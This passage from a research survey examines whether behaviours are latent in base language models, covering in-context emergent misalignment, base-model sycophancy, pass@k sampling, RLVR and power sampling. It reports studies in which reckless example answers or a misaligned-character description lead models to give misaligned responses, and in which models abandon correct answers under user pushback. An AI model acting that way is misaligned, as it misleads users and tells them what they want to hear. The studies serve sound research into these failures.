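Prompting can also produce emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026), Afonin and colleagues found that narrow examples of bad conduct in a prompt could make a model misbehave on unrelated questions without further training. They attribute this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritize the context strengthened the effect.

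Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, looked for the feature of such prompts that causes misaligned responses. Their main model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is post-trained. One version of the prompt presented eight reckless answers, all about money or all about extreme sports, as an assistant's earlier responses, with a space for the next response. The other presented the same answers, word for word, as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered one of 64 test questions. A response counted as misaligned if a judge model found it coherent and scored its alignment below 30 out of 100.

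With the financial answers, 30.6% of responses were misaligned after the assistant version and 0.6% after the document version. With the sports answers, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. Some test questions involved money or danger, so Liu and colleagues also checked 35 that involved neither. On those questions, the rates with the financial answers were 28.6% and 1.1%.

When Liu and colleagues told the model to carry on in the style and attitude of the documents, the misalignment rate in the financial case rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction produced no misalignment when the documents contained sensible advice, and neither did question-and-answer pairs labeled as negative examples. A description of a misaligned character, with no examples, produced a rate of 68.8%. These results fit the persona account of Marks and colleagues, in which such evidence matters because of what it implies about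 the character who is speaking.

Many models did not show the effect. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned responses 10.9% of the time after the financial examples, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none in a smaller test. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference between the two versions, with up to 128 examples. More examples did not strengthen the effect in Gemini either. In a test with a single set of financial examples, Gemini gave misaligned responses about 41% of the time with two examples and about 8% of the time with 64.

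All of these models were post-trained, so the experiment can't show whether the misconduct was latent after pretraining. Chat training might even have created the susceptibility, since it rewards a model for following its context. Testing for latency would require giving a base model the same answers in both versions. A base model that gave a ninth reckless financial answer after eight others would only be continuing the pattern, so the test would need to measure how far the recklessness spread to unrelated questions.

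Prompting and fine-tuning may also work differently. Eight examples of bad medical advice in the prompt made Gemini give misaligned answers to only 4.7% of questions, although fine-tuning on such advice causes broad misconduct in other models. Testing whether prompting and fine-tuning rely on the same features requires comparing the models' internals.

### Telling teaching from elicitation

Suppose a prompt gives a base model ten words in an invented code with their translations, and the model then translates an eleventh. The prompt has produced the behavior, but the model did not know the code beforehand and only had the ability to learn it. With chat manners or reckless advice, it is harder to tell whether the model learned the behavior from the prompt, because pretraining text contains plenty of both.

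One control replaces the answers in the examples with wrong ones. If the model does just as well, the examples can't have taught it how to get from question to answer. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels did little harm on classification and multiple-choice tasks, which suggests that those examples mostly conveyed the kind of task and its format. Zhao and colleagues tried several versions of this control with the three URIAL examples and two base models. These are the MT-Bench scores for first answers:

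| What the examples contained | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each question with another question's answer | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Each question with a random answer from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Each question with a random answer from a different category | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

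The answers alone gave nearly the whole benefit, so the base models evidently needed only a sample of good answers, not a demonstration of how an answer relates to a question. However, mismatching the questions and answers lowered scores substantially, so the models also picked up the relation between them when the prompt showed one. With six examples, mismatching lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 2.13. A failure with false answers is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may be following the false examples.

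Another approach keeps the tested ability out of the examples. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) tests whether models can understand garbled text that looks like noise to a human reader. Two base models received eight examples in ordinary language, which showed only the answer format, followed by garbled questions. They got 38% and 42% right, about half their accuracy on the ordinary versions. Because the examples contained no garbled text, the ability to read it must have come from pretraining.

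Lin and colleagues ran a similar check on refusals, though they did not present it as one. Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 for safety with a bare template and 4.88 with URIAL's rules and only the renewable-energy example, almost as high as with all three examples. The shorter prompt contained no example of a refusal, but its rules described harmlessness and declining, and that description was enough for the model to produce the behavior.

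A shorter prompt is less likely to have taught the model the behavior, because it can carry less information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a two-token prompt can carry at most about 33 bits, while a prompt as long as URIAL could in principle carry about 17,000. The two-token openings that Wang and colleagues forced are close to the minimum possible length.

An invented task can provide a baseline for how much the examples in a prompt teach the model. If ten examples raise a base model's score from 0% to 5% on a made-up code and from 0% to 60% on the behavior in question, teaching is unlikely to account for most of the second gain. The comparison is fair only if the two tasks are about equally hard to learn from examples, which is difficult to establish. Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by using models with deliberately hidden abilities, because they know in advance which abilities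 are present.

### When the base model misreads the prompt

If a prompt fails to produce the behavior, that is weak evidence that the base model lacks it, because the prompt's format may have caused the failure. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote gibberish when its prompts contained the chat format's special markers. When the questions were in plain text, its responses could be compared with the tuned model's.

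A prompt can also reproduce one part of a behavior better than another. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the base model Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, depending on the question set, but no more than 22% of its responses had the numbered steps that the tuned version reliably writes. If experimenters scored only the answers, they would conclude that much of the gap between the two models was latent, but they would not conclude this from the layout.

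Worked examples don't always bring out reasoning well, either. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base a standard prompt with four solved mathematics problems, and it got 52.3% of MATH-500 right. Accuracy rose to 83.0% when they also forced the response to start with "Alright" and a comma. A researcher who tried only the four examples might have credited those 30 points to training. With the SmolLM3 base model, by contrast, the best opening raised accuracy from 19.3% to 50.6% when the prompt had no examples but made no difference when it had four.

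Trained models are also sensitive to the prompt format. The reinforcement-trained version of Olmo-3-32B gained nothing from a forced opening under the prompt used in its training, but gained 38 points under a different prompt. A fair comparison therefore has to consider how well the format suits each model.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses prompts to test base models in two ways. The task is to produce random draws that follow a stated distribution, and the error is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. To check that base Llama-3.1-8B understood such requests, the study had it write a list of 20 draws at once, and its error was below 0.20 on all five tasks. The study also compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 in the same plain format. The base model's average error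 was about 0.2, while the tuned model's was 0.317 in the plain format and 0.540 in its chat format, so roughly two thirds of the apparent difference between the models depended on the format.

### The dispute over sycophancy in base models

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested for it with a short biography in which a user states an opinion, followed by a question with two possible answers. Large models strongly preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion, even before any reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the behavior appeared to be present in the base model.

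The blogger nostalgebraist doubted this, because there is no obvious reason for a base model to predict that a character called "Assistant" will share the user's views. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist ran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's base models. The model davinci gave the answer that matched the user's view 53.7% of the time, where 50% means no preference. A reader who worked at OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two of OpenAI's tuned models were clearly sycophantic.

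The wording of the prompt could have explained why nostalgebraist's results differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic's prompt began the Assistant's reply with "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist had left out. Restoring the phrase moved davinci's score to 56.7% and that of the newer davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%. Perez suggested that the difference might instead come from the scoring method. Nostalgebraist had averaged probabilities, while the original experiment counted the questions on which the user's side was more probable. Switching to that count changed the results little.

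Differences between the models, and presumably their training data, are the better explanation in this case, since neither the prompt's ending nor the choice of statistic determined the result. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Google's PaLM models also became more sycophantic with size, and that instruction tuning increased sycophancy further.

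More recent base models show a clear preference for the user's side. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three open base models agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time on the same family of questions, and their final versions 92% to 94%. These figures are not directly comparable with nostalgebraist's, because Yang and colleagues had a judge read the written responses and discarded any without a clear stance, while nostalgebraist compared the probabilities of two letters. The result also depends on which checkpoint is treated as the base model. In SmolLM3, most of the increase came during mid-training, which some developers complete before they release a "base" model.

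The prompt matters far more when the user objects to an answer the model has already given than when the user makes a claim before the question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations in 13 base and post-trained checkpoints, using multiple-choice questions. A claim placed before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", moved every base model toward B. But the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Much of the apparent deference is therefore a response to the letter being mentioned.

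In the second situation, the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after a correct answer. The base models mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained checkpoint changed its answer more often than its base model did. Yao and colleagues had to exclude the base version of OLMo-2 because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. For the other models, switching between plain text and the chat format neither created nor removed the behavior.

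The base model Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, and its results vary widely depending on how the user objects. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", it abandoned at most about 20% of its correct answers at any level of confidence. When the user named another option, it switched to that option about half the time. Yang and colleagues asked it open-ended mathematics and medical questions, then challenged its answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some with justifications and citations. Its score for abandoning correct answers was 59%, compared with 46% for Tülu 3, a chat model built on it. Post-training therefore made the model less sycophantic on this test, although it made the model more sycophantic when the user asked only "Are you sure?"

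The rate of changed answers can also mislead when the wording is the same. Yao and colleagues define a model's lead as the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests, and the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces the lead:

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. For example, a base model with a lead of 1 switches when a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, but a trained model with a lead of 6 does not switch when pushed by 3, even though that push is twice as large. Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of 2 to 20, so a trained model can change fewer answers even if suggestions push it just as far.

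A base model's agreement may be a prediction that the next speaker on the page will agree, and the prompt determines whether that speaker is an assistant, a friend or a stranger on a forum. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) dropped the phrase "I believe the answer is" when testing a base model, on the grounds that post-training establishes "I" as the user and "you" as the model. It used the same pronoun-free wording for the tuned model.

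## Sampling the base model many times

Prompts can teach a base model as well as reveal what it can already do. Repeated sampling avoids this problem because it changes neither the weights nor the question. The experimenter asks the base model the same question hundreds or thousands of times, and a program checks each answer. If even one answer is right and its reasoning is sound, the base model could already solve the problem, at least occasionally.

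The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy.

Nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing k answers and noting whether any is right gives a very noisy estimate, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives one that is too low on average. The standard method is to draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

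1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. With eight answers, one of them correct, and k = 4, 35 of the 70 possible choices leave out the correct answer, so the estimate is 50%. When k equals n, the estimate is 100% if any answer is correct and 0% otherwise, so one correct answer in 1,024 gives the same estimate as 1,024 correct answers.

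### Lucky guesses and missed abilities

Every answer on AIME, a high-school math competition, is an integer from 0 to 999. A uniformly random guess is right 0.1% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 1,024 guesses is right is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. With that many guesses per problem, random guessing would solve about 19 problems in a 30-problem set.

Guessing does so well because the checker can in effect supply the whole answer. Picking out one of 1,024 answers as correct supplies up to 10 bits of information, and an integer below 1,000 contains just under 10 bits. A working computer program contains far more, so luck is a much less plausible explanation if a base model writes one within 1,024 attempts.

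Repeated failures also don't prove that the base model can never succeed. After no successes in 1,024 attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 0.29% at 95% confidence, or about one in 340. At that rate, reinforcement learning that makes eight attempts each time it visits a problem would find a correct answer about once every 43 visits.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

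Yue and colleagues ran the best-known study that uses this test, and their small perplexity experiment only supplemented it. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with RLVR versions from three public projects (SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero and DAPO). The benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 competitions, with MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench in between. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. They drew up to 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the two competitions.

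With one attempt, the RLVR models did better. As the number of attempts (k) grew, the base models caught up, usually between tens and hundreds of attempts, and then moved ahead. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models still overtook them.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently, but that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can solve.

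The curves looked much the same for programming and for mathematics problems with images. But the starting models in those experiments had already been through instruction tuning or distillation, so the results can't show what pretraining alone had provided. In one listed range of programming problems, the RLVR model solved a problem that its starting model missed.

Even in mathematics, the base model did not always outperform the fine-tuned models. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, a widely used method that scores each response relative to a small group of responses to the same problem. The table shows results, in percent, for GRPO at three points in training and for a second algorithm, Reinforce++.

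| Model | Omni-MATH, one attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |

At 256 attempts, all six algorithms beat the base model on MATH-500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and three were very slightly ahead on the Omni-MATH test problems. More clearly, GRPO's score at 256 attempts fell as training continued. Training also made the model's output less varied, but this explains only part of the drop. When the researchers raised an RLVR model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its sampling is) until its output was as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly but still trailed the base model.

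Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after supervised fine-tuning on long solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and it scored well above the base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation passes on new patterns of reasoning. Under Li and Liu's definition, problems that only the distilled model solves would count as creation for that sampling budget. But the test does not show what the student learned from the teacher's solutions. It may have learned new mathematical methods, or it may have learned to keep working and checking for longer with methods it already had.

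### Did the base model reason or guess?

Because guessing could inflate their scores, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to each model's hardest problems, those it solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model occasionally got right without writing out any reasoning. Seven of the remaining problems were among the base model's hardest. One was ambiguous, and the base model had a sound solution for five of the other six. The RLVR model had sound solutions for four of six.

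These readings are strong evidence for the problems they cover, because the test is whether the base model can produce a correct derivation. But half a dozen AIME problems can't show how much of the base model's lead at large k comes from guessing.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed an automatic check of the reasoning called CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). An answer counts only if it is correct and another language model approves the reasoning that led to it. The estimator is the same, except that c is the number of answers that pass both checks. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO version, running an 8-billion-parameter judge several times on each solution.

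The base model again caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have seen in pretraining. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions. The trained model did no better than the base model on Minerva.

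Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding answers alone can favor sound reasoning. Suppose the model reasons soundly with probability s. Sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability a, and unsound reasoning does so with a smaller probability b. GRPO gives each response a score equal to its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the standard deviation σ. In large groups, the average scores are:

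- sound reasoning: (1 − s)(a − b)/σ, which is positive
- unsound reasoning: −s(a − b)/σ, which is negative

Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, but this doesn't show that the reasoning is new. If s is zero, the model never samples any sound reasoning for training to reinforce, so the proof describes how training amplifies something the model already does at least occasionally.

Every CoT-Pass@K score depends on the judge that checks the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges in September 2026, including the one from the original study. They made small edits to each of 720 correct solutions by simple text replacement, so they knew in advance which versions contained errors. The table shows how often each judge approved the reasoning.

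| Judge | Unedited | One number in the middle changed | Only the final answer changed | Wrong answer substituted throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% | 18% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 98% | 98% | 34% | 54% |
| Original 8B judge | 90% | 92% | 71% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge's verdicts. The two larger judges' verdicts depended mainly on whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and they approved a wrong answer more often when the error ran through the whole solution. The original judge approved most wrong answers in either case.

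The judges did reject many solutions by older models. Requiring the main judge's approval lowered the score at 64 attempts by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Wen and colleagues studied a Qwen2.5 model, so their judge may have detected a real difference between the base model's solutions and the trained model's. The reasoning before a lucky guess often leads to a different answer, and a judge that checks whether the reasoning and the final answer agree can catch some of these cases. But a judge that misses planted errors can't establish that the solutions it approves are sound, so the gap on AIME is not good evidence that the base model lacked sound solutions.

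The audit by Taşaltı and colleagues also shows how much a limit on response length can affect the count of solvable problems. For two Qwen3.5 models in their long-reasoning mode, raising the token limit increased the score on AIME 2026 at 64 attempts from 40.0% to 96.7%. Most of the earlier failures were responses that hit the lower limit. Because RLVR often makes responses longer, a tight limit can make a trained model appear to solve fewer problems than it can.

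### Requiring more than one success

Requiring a minimum success rate also reduces the effect of guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's answers are correct. Suppose one model is right half the time on every problem, and another is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%. Cover@τ shows the trade-off between solving more problems and solving them reliably. The first model covers every problem up to τ = 0.5 and none above it, while the second covers half of them at any threshold above zero.

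Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

All success-rate thresholds count equally when k = 1, but when k = 1,024, thresholds below 0.3% carry 95% of the weight. So at large k, the score mostly measures how many problems have a success rate above zero.

Dragoi and colleagues give an example with probability problems whose test set contains only 30 different answers. Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. It solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among the 30 answers would give a 97% chance of solving any one problem within 100 attempts. On a harder version of the task, the base model solved far more problems than the RLVR models when each had many attempts, but its share fell sharply when a problem counted as solved only if at least 2.5%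 of attempts were correct. Averaged over five such tasks, the base model solved 14.9% of problems in at least 20% of attempts, compared with 22.7% for GRPO. When the required success rate was 80%, the base model solved 1.1% and GRPO solved 12.0%.

A threshold removes rare abilities along with guesses. A base model that writes a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts fails Cover@τ at 2.5%, although one correct proof is enough to establish the ability. If the model succeeds more reliably after training, the training may only have strengthened an existing ability. Cover@τ is therefore better suited to measuring how useful a model is than to deciding what was latent in it. Comparing the success rate on each problem with the rate expected from guessing is a better test of latent ability.

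### Trained models that stay ahead

The base model doesn't always catch up with its trained version. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models on 92,000 problems from six fields, including mathematics, programming, logic and reading tables. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model caught up at k = 64, much as in the earlier study, but the trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model at every k they tried.

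Size alone can't explain this difference, because the 32B DAPO model started from the same base model and lost its lead on the same benchmark. The training data, recipe and sampling settings also differed. Cheng and colleagues found that a higher temperature, or a looser cutoff for improbable tokens, raised the trained model's score at large k, so whether and where two curves cross depends partly on the sampling settings.

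They saw a larger benefit from training on zebra puzzles, in which the solver must find the one arrangement that fits a list of clues about, say, who lives in which house. Both trained models stayed above their base models at large k. The puzzles are probably much rarer in pretraining text than competition mathematics, and unlike mathematics, logic improved substantially only when the training data included logic problems. We would expect this pattern if training had taught a skill, but it isn't proof, because a base model that rarely succeeds may need training on the task itself before a latent ability becomes usable. Synthetic tasks that the base model never solves make a cleaner test.

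### Why training lowers scores at large k

Exact reweighting with a right-or-wrong reward would never make a solvable problem harder. Recent explanations for the loss therefore focus on the effects of sampling only a few attempts per problem during training.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that nearly all the training goes to problems the model already solves when given many attempts. Training typically makes eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10^-15, so making the model more reliable on that problem can hardly raise its score at 256 attempts. The update still concentrates probability on the solutions that happened to be sampled, and it changes weights that the model also uses for other problems.

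They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Most of the decline in the range of problems the model could solve came during those 15 passes.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, describes how a rare solution can be lost. If the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer. GRPO scores each response relative to its group, so when all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems make the model more confident in its usual approaches. The model may almost stop producing the rare solution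 before it is ever sampled in training.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that this loss may be only the first stage of training. In their analysis, the expected change in a token's score before softmax is proportional to the token's current probability. The probability of a rare but excellent token therefore barely changes at first, while the probabilities of common, fairly good tokens grow quickly. Once those are close to their maximum, their growth slows, and occasional samples of the rare token can start to raise its probability. Long enough training could then widen the range of problems the model solves.

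This second stage is mathematically possible, but the longer runs described above show no sign of it. Performance at large k kept falling both in GRPO between 150 and 450 steps and in Yuan and colleagues' 20-pass run. The second stage may need still longer training or a different method. Yao, Yu and colleagues recommend learning only from the responses that score below their group's average, which they found kept more of the base model's variety.

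### A narrower model may still have learned something

If training lowers scores at large k for reasons like these, a lower score can't show that the trained model learned nothing new. Suppose a base model solves 80 of 100 problems, and training makes 12 of them unsolvable and 5 others solvable. The trained model solves 73, and the seven-point drop hides the five gains. Comparing the lists of solved problems, as Yue and colleagues did for AIME, can reveal such gains, but a list of 30 problems leaves little room for them to appear. These lists also don't show whether two models solved the same problem in different ways, perhaps one by trying cases and the other by a general argument.

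To look for hidden gains, Yuan and colleagues took the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them throughout training. Some became solvable, mostly early on, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. They conclude that RLVR extends what a model can solve and that the losses hide these gains.

However, a model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% on it. A problem that goes from 0.1% to 5% would usually count as newly solvable in this experiment, although training only made the model succeed more often. With 10,000 attempts, some of the newly solvable problems might well have counted as solvable from the start. The result does still show that a falling total doesn't rule out gains.

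In a further experiment, they trained only on problems where all eight current attempts had failed. This raised the score at 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Since there were no correct answers to reinforce, training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. According to the analysis by Yao, Yu and colleagues, lowering one token's probability raises the others in proportion to the probability they already have. If that carries over to whole solutions, the improvement came from solutions the base model could already produce but seldom did. The training would then have elicited existing abilities, even where it seems to have added new ones.

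The losses also seem avoidable. Yuan and colleagues built a training method that gives most of its weight to problems with few or no successes. On OlympiadBench, it raised accuracy with one attempt from 28.5% to 37.1%. The score with 256 attempts stayed at the base model's 78.5%, whereas a standard method lowered it to 68.7%. On AIME 2025, the new method raised the score with 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3%, though that is only three more problems on a 30-problem test.

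### Sampling that favors the base model's likeliest responses

With pass@k, a checker picks out the correct answer after the model has produced many wrong ones. Power sampling tries to obtain a good answer from the base model without a checker. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw responses from the base model's distribution raised to a power α greater than 1 and rescaled to sum to one:

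q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x)^α

Raising each response's probability to a power α greater than 1, then renormalizing, makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely. If one response is twice as probable as another, with α = 4 it becomes 16 times as probable. If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, as many have suggested, this kind of sampling should produce a similar improvement.

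Lowering the temperature also sharpens the distribution, but one token at a time, which gives different results. In a variant of an example by Karan and Du, each response has two tokens. The base model gives "ab" a probability of 0.45, "ba" and "bb" 0.275 each, and "aa" zero. The most probable response begins with "a", but "b" is the more probable first token, at 0.55. With α = 2, lowering the temperature squares the probabilities of the first tokens, giving weights of 0.45² for "a" and 0.55² for "b", so only 40% of responses begin with "a". Power sampling squares the probabilities of whole responses, giving weights of 0.45² for "a" and 0.275² + 0.275² for "b", so 57% begin with "a". It favors a token that leads to one very likely response over a token that leads to several less likely ones. This may matter in a calculation, where a probable first step can lead only to improbable continuations.

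Computing the new distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard technique for drawing samples from a distribution known only up to a constant factor:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
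3. The algorithm compares the probabilities of the old and new versions and decides whether to keep the new one. When the base model makes the proposals by ordinary sampling, the new version replaces the old with probability min(1, r^(α−1)), where r is its probability divided by that of the old version. With α = 4, a version half as probable replaces the old one an eighth of the time.
4. After a set number of rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

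The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which was already post-trained. With a single final response, power sampling came close to GRPO on MATH-500. It could do better than GRPO on programming problems and on the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval 2.0, both unlike the mathematics used in GRPO training. Its responses also stayed varied, so it did much better than GRPO when each was allowed several attempts.

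When this procedure solves a problem, that is better evidence of latency than a high pass@k, because the procedure uses only the base model and the question, with no outside signal of which answers are right. It uses much more computation per answer, though, and any claim that the ability is accessible should account for that.

However, it is easy to do well on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B already solves 96% of its problems within 256 attempts, and Wang and colleagues matched reinforcement learning on it with a two-token opening. On harder problems, Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the token-borrowing experiments, found in 2026 that power sampling gained little over simpler decoding.

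A likely reason is that reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of a response by a factor that depends on its reward, while power sampling multiplies it by a factor that depends on how probable it already was. The two favor the same responses only when the correct ones are also the likely ones. Suppose that on a hard problem a typical wrong solution is ten times as probable as a correct one. Power sampling with α = 4 makes it 10,000 times as probable, so a correct solution that a checker would have found in a few hundred ordinary samples almost never appears. A failure of power sampling therefore shows that the base model's own probabilities don't pick out the right answer, but the model may still have the ability to produce it. If reinforcement learning then succeeds on such problems, it has done more than sharpen the original distribution, although the base model may already have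 produced correct solutions at a low rate.

### Behaviors with no correct answer

Each of these methods needs a way to select the responses that count. Pass@k needs an outside checker to determine whether any of the sampled answers is right. Power sampling scores responses using the base model's own probabilities. For mathematics and programming, a good checker is usually available, though it can still undercount by rejecting correct answers because of their layout. When Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct final answer anywhere in the response instead of only in the expected place, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark.

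There is no answer key for manners or misconduct, so a person or another language model has to judge the responses. At large k, the judge's mistakes add up just as guesses do. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses as misconduct, a model that never misbehaves has a 64% chance of failing the test in 1,024 attempts. Someone therefore has to read the flagged responses, as Yue and colleagues did with the hardest mathematics problems.

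Even with a perfect judge, a single instance of a behavior shows only that the model can produce it, not that it tends to. A base model will probably say at least once in 1,000 attempts that machines should rule over humans, but emergent misalignment is a change in how often a model says such things. The test should therefore compare rates in ordinary single responses, and a few hundred samples are enough to distinguish the 20% rate that Betley and colleagues found from a rate of 1%. Rates also matter when testing for a chat assistant's manner, since users notice habits that appear in nearly every response.

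In the coin-flip test, an extreme case, a base model that treats the coin as fair chooses the harmless task at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Pass@k would therefore make the bias seem latent, although the base model has none. Power sampling would not produce a bias, because two equal probabilities raised to the same power are still equal.

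## Measuring how little training brings the behavior out

Prompting and repeated sampling don't change the base model's weights, so they can miss a behavior that no obvious prompt and no practical number of samples would produce. Another approach is to train the base model as little as possible. If a tiny amount of added information makes the behavior appear, most of what the behavior requires must already have been in the model.

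A program that solved school mathematics problems from scratch would need the rules of arithmetic, a fair amount of English and some everyday knowledge about prices and journeys, which is too much to fit into a few hundred bits. So if a fine-tuning update of a few hundred bits takes a model from failing such problems to solving them, the update can't contain the mathematics and can only make the model use what it already has.

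Applying this argument requires measuring how much information the training added. Researchers have measured it in the training examples, in the trained weights, and in the length of a program that adapts the model.

### Counting the bits that training absorbs

Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL), which measures how much information a model gains from its training examples. EDL relies on the fact that a model's predictions can be used to compress data. If a model gives the correct label probability p, a code based on its predictions can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

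Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the base model and the training questions, but only Alice has the answers (the labels). She wants Bob to end up with the model she gets by training on them. Sending the trained weights could take billions of bits, so she sends the labels instead:

1. Alice encodes the first label using the current model's predictions and sends it to Bob.
2. Bob decodes it with his identical copy of the model.
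3. Both train on that example in exactly the same way, so their copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this with the next label until the data run out.

Some of the bits Alice sends concern details that even the finished model can't predict, such as a choice between two equally good wordings. EDL subtracts these:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

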